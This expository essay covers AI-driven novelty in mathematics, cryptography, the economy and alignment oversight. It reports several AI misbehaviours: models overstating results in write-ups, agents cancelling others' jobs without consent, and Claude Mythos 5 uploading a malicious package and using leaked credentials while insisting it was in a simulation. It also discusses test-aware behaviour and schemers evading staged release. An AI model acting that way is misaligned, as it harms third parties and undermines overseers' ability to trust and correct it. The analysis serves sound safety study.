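In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had already given a general account of such sequences, which they call "autocurricula": series of challenges that learners create for one another. Someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much space as possible, would put stones around the edge and have nothing left to learn, but playing against opponents has kept people busy for millennia. The same thing happens in nature, where early photosynthesising organisms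 filled the air with oxygen, which made other forms of life possible.

A sequence of this kind can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each answer to the last strategy brings back an old one. Programs that learn by playing themselves can forget how to beat their earlier versions, so designers usually train them against many of those versions. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles because their cultural memory is exceptionally long. If so, accumulation is the part of the loop that most distinguishes people from other animals.

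### How much of the loop exists in late 2026

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not have the full loop to any significant degree. He didn't deny that they had some discernment, but he objected that what they worked out didn't last. A person who spots a mistake can give up the belief for good, and scientists correct textbooks for the next generation. A model could keep a correction only within its context window, the text it can process at once, unless developers retrained it.

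Mathematics has moved furthest since then. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

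A proof checker can reject a wrong step but can't identify promising approaches, and a blind search would never find a proof that long. So Claude and Alpöge must have had good judgement between them about which ideas to try, although the result doesn't show how much of that judgement was Claude's.

People also still have to do some of the checking. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that a formal proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and that a human expert often has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Many AI results don't come with a formal proof. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, and the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% included proof code that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts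 the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

The evidence on AI research is more mixed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. These results are impressive, but the models did not choose the goals, and right answers were mostly easy to recognise.

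The research group Epoch AI set a task closer to discovery in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This may be worse for the loop than the low scores, since a researcher who thinks a failed idea worked will build on it.

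Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better at Epoch's task, but they still didn't fully solve it. Much of the accumulation in AI currently happens this way. People publish a finding, developers train new models on data that includes it, and the new models start from there. Byrnes regards this as different from what humans did. People have roughly the same brains as their ancestors who made stone tools, yet they went on to build nuclear weapons. Models have improved mostly because developers gave them more computing power, new data and better training. METR's trend is therefore strong evidence that models are becoming more capable, but only weak evidence that any one model can keep improving on its own.

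Other kinds of memory are filling part of the gap. Agents can write notes to a file and read them in a later session, and anyone can build on a proof once it is in a shared library. Notes preserve conclusions, but they don't change the model that reads them, so its judgement doesn't mature as a mathematician's does over a career. Research on continual learning has the harder goal of letting a model keep changing after release without losing what it already knew.

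Byrnes's claim therefore still looks right for a single model working alone in a field without quick checks, but much weaker for mathematics. An AI also doesn't have to complete the loop alone to create options its training never covered, because people can supply the missing parts.

### From a result to an option

A discovery creates a new option only when someone has an affordable way to apply it and access to something they can apply it to. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would let mathematicians drop an assumption from many theorems, but it would give hardly anyone something new to do outside mathematics.

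Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and verifies who sent it, shows the difference. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals couldn't exploit them, but the findings were useful to the people who choose new standards. eSecurity Planet, in *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, put the model's research time at about 60 hours and noted that such work might expose weak designs before they become standards. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says there could be no better time for AI to become good at this, because the internet is already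 moving to new methods, provided that AI doesn't undermine all of those as well.

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The companies are withholding their methods. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards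 or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

As with box surfing, the possibility had existed all along. Users of the affected systems had been safe because nobody knew how to exploit it, or at least nobody who used the knowledge openly. The two companies knew of the discovery first, then the US government, and some other firms heard before the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, acknowledging a briefing whose details he couldn't share. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly urged operators of national security systems to move to the new standards faster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The findings were therefore already changing what people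 did, although officials and the companies had reported no attack that used them.

Timetables for replacing the older methods changed within weeks. In late October, the US standards agency NIST planned to disallow them after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*). By 4 December it was considering a faster schedule (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own transition up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Others will take longer. A security executive quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) expects the most trouble at critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff, and some equipment can't be updated at all.

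Even a quick upgrade doesn't protect everything. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in order to read it later. Suppose someone sends a message by an older method in year $t$, it has to stay secret for $k$ years, and a usable attack on that method becomes available in year $a$. If an adversary has kept a copy, the secret gets out too early whenever

$$a < t + k.$$

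This condition doesn't include the date of the upgrade. An attack available in 2035 would expose a medical record sent in 2026 that should stay private for 20 years, even if the hospital had changed its systems in 2028. A password that its owner replaces every year would be safe. One discovery can therefore seriously harm some people many years later and do no harm to others.

These events also put other AI systems in a slightly unfamiliar position. A model trained on text from before December 2026 would have learned that finishing the move by 2030 was prompt. If it tells a hospital that now, its advice is out of date partly because of discoveries other models helped make. This is a modest case of self-induced novelty, and no AI had to act on its own to cause it.

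People made most of the important decisions. Researchers chose to test the models on cryptography, and the companies decided whom to tell and what to withhold. Because the companies are withholding their methods, outsiders can't judge how much of the work the models did unaided. A model that found a cryptographic weakness by itself would still need computing power and access to a target before attacking became an option, and its aims would determine whether it preferred that option to its others.

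The two companies are trying to keep the finding from turning into such an option. They have restricted access to it, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models don't help develop new attacks. But they can't restrict what others discover, and they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. Secrecy gives defenders an unknown amount of time to change their systems.

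## How AI gathers resources and reshapes the economy

A model that works out how to make a new material still needs chemicals, equipment and money before it can make any. AI systems get such resources mostly from people. Companies build data centres, users pay for the systems' time, and people give some agents bank cards and accounts so that the agents can spend money themselves. Prices, jobs and institutions also adjust to what AI does, which changes conditions for everyone, including other AI systems.

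Each of these processes can give an unchanged behaviour new effects, even if the AI system does not seek resources or influence. A model that recommends the same supplier to everyone does no harm with a thousand users, but with 100 million it could empty the supplier's warehouse. Eagerness to please makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to, but it may lead an agent that runs a shop to give away stock. A model that advises school leavers to start out in a call centre may be right when its developers train it and wrong two years later, because chatbots have taken over some of the work.

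### Trillions of dollars in commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Future leases make up $1.3 trillion of the total, with some running for 30 years. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times their level a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. The companies report their commitments differently, and some of the money isn't for data centres.

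The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes this as larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms. Long commitments are hard to reverse, and a company that owes decades of rent has good reason to look for new uses for its computers if the first ones fall short.

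The AI boom has raised American output by much less than the amount spent on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP. Furman estimates that the boom raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that AI investment contributed less to GDP growth than to demand.

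An earlier calculation by Furman implied a much larger effect. Without data centres and information processing technology, US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% at an annual rate, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. That calculation removes the technology spending and holds everything else constant. The newer estimate accounts for imports and changes in interest rates, so it is a better measure of the boom's effect.

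Some other kinds of investment have shrunk. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on building factories fell 22% in a year after adjusting for costs. AI can contribute by raising demand and therefore interest rates, which makes other projects more expensive to finance. Nobody has shown how much of the fall is due to AI.

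### Output that buys more capital

Buying more machines normally brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to run them. In a textbook model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%.

AI might remove this limit. If money can buy AI labour as well as machines, doubling capital doubles everything that production needs, and output doubles too. Let $K$ be the amount of capital and $A$ the output that each unit of it produces in a year, so that

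$$Y = AK.$$

Suppose people reinvest a share $s$ of output, and a fraction $\delta$ of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by $sAK - \delta K$ a year. Dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate of both capital and output:

$$g = sA - \delta.$$

With $s = 0.25$, $A = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.06$, growth is 4% a year and the economy doubles in about 18 years. If better AI doubles $A$ to 0.8, growth rises to 14% and the economy doubles in just over five years. Part of each year's output is invested in capital for the next year, so AI's resources grow even if no system is trying to accumulate them.

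Scarce inputs can quickly undo this. If rising demand doubles the price of capital, the same savings buy half as much of it, and growth falls back to 4% even with $A$ at 0.8. Input prices have already begun to rise on a small scale. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that data centres have pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips enough to raise overall inflation. Fast obsolescence also slows growth. If a fifth of the capital became worthless each year, an $A$ of 0.8 would give no growth.

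The assumption that capital can buy everything is also doubtful, because some work may have to stay with people. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the labour behind every product stays human, and AI makes the rest free. Output per worker can then rise to at most $1/f$ times its old level, however capable the AI is. If half the labour stays human, for example, output per worker can at most double.

But $f$ can fall. If it goes from a half to a quarter over ten years, the ceiling rises by about 7% a year, far faster than rich economies normally grow. If it reaches zero, people are no longer a bottleneck and the first model applies again. Growth models therefore give modest or explosive results depending largely on whether they include essential work that AI can't do. Nobody can tell from the equations whether such work will remain, because that depends on what AI will be able to do and what people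 will let it do.

Adoption takes time too. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (冯, 2026), Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no results yet, which lowers their productivity. Most have barely started. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Furman's best guess is that labour productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

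### What productivity and jobs show so far

The measured effect of AI on productivity is still very small. Furman thought in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, and in November called the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agree that the effect on the whole economy has been small. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly to causes older than generative AI, and find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

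CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that excludes output growth from adding workers or equipment, or from working either harder. By this measure, productivity grew 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may have to nearly triple for the technology companies' investment to pay off.

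These figures are evidence against any claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years. The San Francisco figure ends in March 2026, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, so neither covers the models released in the autumn.

Effects are easier to find in single occupations. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts employment in the world's call centres 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year before in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the 62 before that, going back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of the workers who leave call centres move into better-paid jobs such as technical support or software.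 Half go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

By contrast, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes overseas call centre employment as still growing fast, and *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes continued growth in Philippine outsourcing, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. These reports may all be right, because the Philippine figure covers much more than call centres, and work that moves from a rich country to a cheaper one can raise employment there while the world total falls. The timing of the global decline suggests that chatbots contributed to it, but doesn't prove it.

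Better tools don't always reduce the demand for workers. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said that hospitals want more radiologists than before because each can now read far more scans with AI.

### Agents that run shops and make deals

People now let agents spend money directly. According to Fortune, Mark Zuckerberg says that more than 10 million people have used Muse, Meta's personal agent, and that demand was so high that he had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Google has developed a payment system for agents with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

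In Anthropic's *Project Vend* experiment (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing what to stock and setting prices. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

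Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents welcomed a proposed contract to fix the price of onions for January, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

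Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice. This is a small, clear case of a trained disposition carrying over to a new role and doing harm. The problems were also fairly easy to repair, since procedures and better information helped a lot without any training in shopkeeping.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened a real store in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. NDTV's *Andon Market* reports that Luna got a three-year lease, a credit card and a budget of $100,000. Luna hired two full-time workers, although Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna's errors included telling a reporter that the store sold tea, which it doesn't,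 and trying to hire a painter in Afghanistan while struggling with a website's country menu.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used AI agents as both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded on their behalf with $100 each and no human involvement. In the run whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

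In two of three parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their agent in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in those runs, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If the same happened in larger markets, customers couldn't be relied on to complain when a rival's better agent was costing them money.

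*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of trade on a larger scale, in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents shopped on behalf of customers, and others represented invented businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. They could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search system worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from responding quickly as from offering good quality.

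An AI shopping agent that takes the first decent offer does little harm in a market where businesses don't know that it does this. Once most customers use such agents, a restaurant can gain more from faster software than from better food. The agents' preference would be the same, but the restaurants would have changed in response to it.

### Many agents, one budget

Agents can also change one another's conditions by drawing on the same resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five leading models on 77 scenarios in four settings. These were researchers sharing too little computing time for all their jobs, programmers trying to get fixes into a shared project before a deadline, urgent patients competing for appointments at a fully booked clinic,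 and groups sharing a food order or a booking. Any single request was well within the models' abilities.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software fixes (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic (% of urgent patients handled properly) | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

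The teams in the table could message each other. With the computing budget, teams that couldn't communicate reached only 7% and 2%. In the shared orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as a team did.

The causes varied. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent several times per run, although those runs usually scored higher. In the shared orders, users' requests almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to consider them.

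Each problem had a remedy, but none worked for all of them. A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, telling every agent to book urgent patients for the same day raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's. For the shared orders, a lead agent made hardly any difference, but a software rule that blocked an agent from checking out until it had read its messages helped.

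Another difficulty is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice from the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same record each chose which resource to request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of a model called Sol completed 6.00 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. Total requests for one option, A, were almost the same in both cases (158 and 160 out of 216), so the different numbers helped mainly by spreading the choices better within each group. They did not help groups of another model, Haiku, whose agents always chose A.

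A choice that is sensible for one agent can be wasteful when eight others make it too, so a developer who tests one copy at a time will not see the problem.

### When institutions need people less

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even without a sudden advance in AI or any AI turning hostile.

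People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. An institution that treats these people badly enough will eventually suffer for it. If AI can do the work, the institution loses one of its reasons to keep them healthy, educated and content. These effects can then reinforce one another, as when companies that employ few people use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

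A government can start to depend less on its workers even if nobody becomes poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 are wages, and the government taxes all income at 30%. Workers then pay 18 of the 30 units of tax. If AI triples the economy to 300 while wages stay at 60, workers still pay 18, but total tax rises to 90. Their share of the government's revenue falls from 60% to 20%, so the government would risk a much smaller part of its revenue by neglecting them.

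*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher scenario, in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that, because no single agent or event is to blame, much of the protection has to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

There are good replies to this argument. Being useful has never guaranteed good treatment, as the history of slavery shows, and institutions also look after many people whose work they don't need. Retired people in democracies receive pensions and health care partly because they vote. Norway's government gets a lot of money from oil and still serves its citizens well. But Norway was a working democracy before it found the oil, and some other oil states have used the money to avoid answering to their people. The comparison suggests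 that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens economically, and that it matters a lot whether those institutions are in place beforehand.

People could also own the AI or a share of its earnings. This would protect their incomes as long as governments kept enforcing their property rights after needing people less. A more direct reply is that companies will still need people, and may pay them very well, if some essential work still requires humans, as in the growth model with a bottleneck. The argument is then much weaker, at least for people who can do that work.

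*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. The objection is fair, because the disruption AI causes could also slow its progress. Mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI, or leave companies with too few customers to fund new data centres. But a slowdown would help people only if it came while they still had enough influence to make use of the extra time.

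Personal agents might help people defend their interests, for example by explaining a proposed law and finding others who object to it. But in Project Deal, people with weaker agents did worse without realising it, and a company will usually be able to afford a better agent than its customers can.

AI systems can reshape an economy without breaking their rules. In a hypothetical town, an employer's AI answers customers well and cheaply, so the employer stops hiring. A bank's AI correctly rates data centres as safer borrowers than shops that depend on local wages. The tax office's AI focuses on the largest taxpayers, which are now mostly companies, and a lobbyist's AI assistant writes accurate letters for its client. Every system does what its developers trained it to do and would pass a test of its own work. But the town's residents have less income and less say than before, and each system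 now operates in an economy unlike the one described in its training data.

The residents would lose influence even if every agent were honest, though agents could make the loss worse by learning from one another how to cheat. Better behaviour by any one system would not help much. Paliskara and colleagues could appoint a lead or change the checkout rules because they controlled the whole setting. In a real economy, making such changes is mainly the job of governments, and their reasons for doing so might be getting weaker.

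## Whether training and oversight can keep pace with the changes

Governments may be slow to respond as AI changes the economy, but developers can change the AI systems themselves. They choose a system's training data, test the system before release, and can retrain or withdraw it afterwards, none of which Ev could do once she had left.

### The case for control

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that the comparison with evolution is a poor guide to how hard alignment is. Developers try to build systems that behave well in unfamiliar conditions, but natural selection was not directed at producing animals that would keep spreading their genes in such conditions. Developers can watch a system in a wide range of environments, including ones chosen to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout its training, while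 selection could only favour some whole genomes over others. They can also partly inspect a system's internal workings and train against a general desire to reproduce or gain power, which selection rewarded heavily. MacAskill still considers AI takeover a serious risk.

In a 2025 essay on controlling AI motives, Carlsmith stresses how much testing developers can do. They can run a model on a huge variety of prompts at computer speed, find the ones that lead to blackmail, for example, and vary the details until the cause is clear. They can repeat this after each change to the training. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics and law limit them. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will soon go through far more behavioural testing than even people in the most trusted positions do.

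In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed animal breeding as a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. Christiano expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be both across the range of things humans now do. Christiano also suggested that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until abilities were very far beyond today's. This second suggestion is more relevant to whether oversight can keep pace, because the breeders would keep selecting as conditions changed.

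One reply is that breeders can select only for what they perceive. Tigers can be bright orange because their prey can hardly tell orange from green. Similarly, a trait that no test measures can take almost any form and matter later. Another participant in that discussion objected that training doesn't leave such traits to chance, since neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data. This is reassuring only when the simplest rule is the intended one, and in CoinRun "go right" was at least as simple as "find the coin".

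Another forum reply argues that the breeding comparison leaves out the most important change. A chatbot has few options and can barely alter the world, but a much more capable system would have many options and could remake it. Nobody can produce those conditions in order to breed for good behaviour in them. Testers could give the system power gradually or trick it into acting as if it had a lot, but the commenter expects both approaches to fail.

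The reply works well against a breeder who keeps every animal in the same environment. But Christiano's breeders could select again after each change, so the reply shows only that they would act late. How much that matters depends on how late they act and how much damage occurs before then.

### Training on more of the world

The simplest precaution is to train a system on a wider range of situations. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the failure, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem.

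*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how to find such situations without knowing the proxy in advance. In its example, a mouse should look for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of 1,000, and each maze is scored from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then has an average score at most 0.001 below the best possible. Training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best may well produce that mouse. In general, let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the proxy and the true aim call for different behaviour, and let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall that training tolerates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy can pass as nearly optimal.

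Their remedy uses regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score in the same maze. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$, its regret there is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A second program picks the mazes where regret is largest for the mouse to train on. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the program can keep moving the cheese away from the corner, so the rare mazes become common in training. If training gets the worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the mouse will score within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of mazes. Current methods approximate this. In experiments they were better than ordinary training at preventing pursuit of the proxy, but they still failed in some cases.

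The guarantee covers every maze in the space the researchers specified, provided they can train in the revealing mazes and the reward there is reliable. An adversary that can move cheese cannot supply an invention, and if nobody knows whether a use of the invention is good, there is no reliable reward to train on.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, similarly proposes that developers train language models on decisions far beyond those they expect the next release to face. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence people into running the world in a way that nearly everyone would prefer. Training directly on such cases seems safer than hoping that good behaviour in small tasks will extend to them.

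The post compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four. It might fail on one with six, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from its training examples. Adding new examples can shrink these distances, and takes modest resources if they make up a small part of training.

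They could also backfire. Suppose developers reward a system for seeking power throughout most of its training, then add a final stage in which it learns to conclude that it is a helpful assistant with no interest in power. If the system reasons well, it might later decide that this conclusion was a mistake. The post reports no experiments on how often this would happen, but calls for some.

Benjamin Plaut (2026), in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that training can never be broad enough, because a system may eventually face a situation that was not possible when its training ended. Even a system that generalizes well cannot always work out what to do. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If someone leaves a vase there, nothing in the robot's training shows whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. People know the answer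 because they know about vases, and the robot needs to get that information from somewhere.

The vase example applies less to current systems than to a simple robot, because a large language model would have read about vases. It still applies to new things that nobody has written about.

### Testing in an imitation of the future

Some tests require conditions that do not exist. Carlsmith asks how a developer could find out what an AI would do if someone had really cured cancer or invented nanotechnology. The test might be safe, but nobody can run it today. Developers may also have too little data. If a task takes many months to complete and assess, they may see a few examples but not the thousands needed for training.

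A tester can simulate the conditions after a cure by writing fake news reports and patient records, then watching how the model responds. The simulation has to include whatever would affect the model's behaviour. A real cure would change hospital budgets, pension costs and the value of drug companies, and other AI systems would respond to those changes. A tester who could predict these effects accurately would already know much of what the test was meant to find out.

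The model must also act in the imitation as it would in reality. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents shows how hard this is to establish. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

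Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to take that evidence as real when Anthropic showed it to them piece by piece. Anthropic then restarted the model at several points in the incident, with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model mentioned possible real harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

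Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. Before every harmful action, the newer models stated that the environment was simulated. The 30% is hard to interpret because they were right. A model that acts badly only when it believes it is in a simulation may be harmless in reality, but it may also mistake reality for a simulation, as Mythos 5 appeared to do.

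The same mistake could be more likely in a world that AI has changed. Such a world would contain many things absent from training, and a model that has met strange situations mainly in tests might treat strangeness as a sign of a test. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it does, simulated futures would be a less reliable way to prepare a model for real ones.

Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no solution within the permitted systems, but it has since added one. Testers missed a wrongly connected computer, which is a much simpler surprise than a cure for cancer.

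### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can give a system access to the real world gradually instead of imitating real conditions. They might release it to 1% of users, or give it a bank card with a low limit, and extend its reach if nothing goes wrong. This produces evidence from real use, and early mistakes should be small. Carlsmith also points out that if a system behaves well the first time it has a dangerous option, that is meaningful evidence that the developer's methods work. The developer can then use the system's labour to help prepare for the next stage.

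Some effects appear only at full scale, however. For example, restaurants have little reason to adapt to shopping agents that take the first offer while only 1% of customers use them. They have more reason once most customers do, but by then the release is nearly complete. Early trial results would therefore be accurate about the agents but would not show how the market changes once they are common.

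A system that plans ahead may also behave differently at each stage. The forum commenter who criticised the breeding comparison likens staged release to testing a rebellious general with one battalion at a time. A general who wants to seize the capital has no reason to try it with a single battalion, so the government learns little from the general's loyalty at that stage. The comparison depends on the system already having such a plan. Early stages are more informative for a system without one, though testers still can't learn from them how it will treat options it hasn't discovered yet.

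As an AI becomes more capable, fewer stages of testing are safe. Carlsmith gives the example of a superintelligence so good at manipulation that any long conversation with it could be dangerous, so testers could hardly start with short conversations and work up to longer ones.

### Agents that ask for help

Developers could train a system to notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation instead of trying to anticipate every one. The system would then ask a person what to do, and wait or take a safe default action in the meantime. Plaut prefers this to constant supervision, which would need too many people and would often be too slow to stop an action. A second AI could supervise, but it might fail in the same unfamiliar situation.

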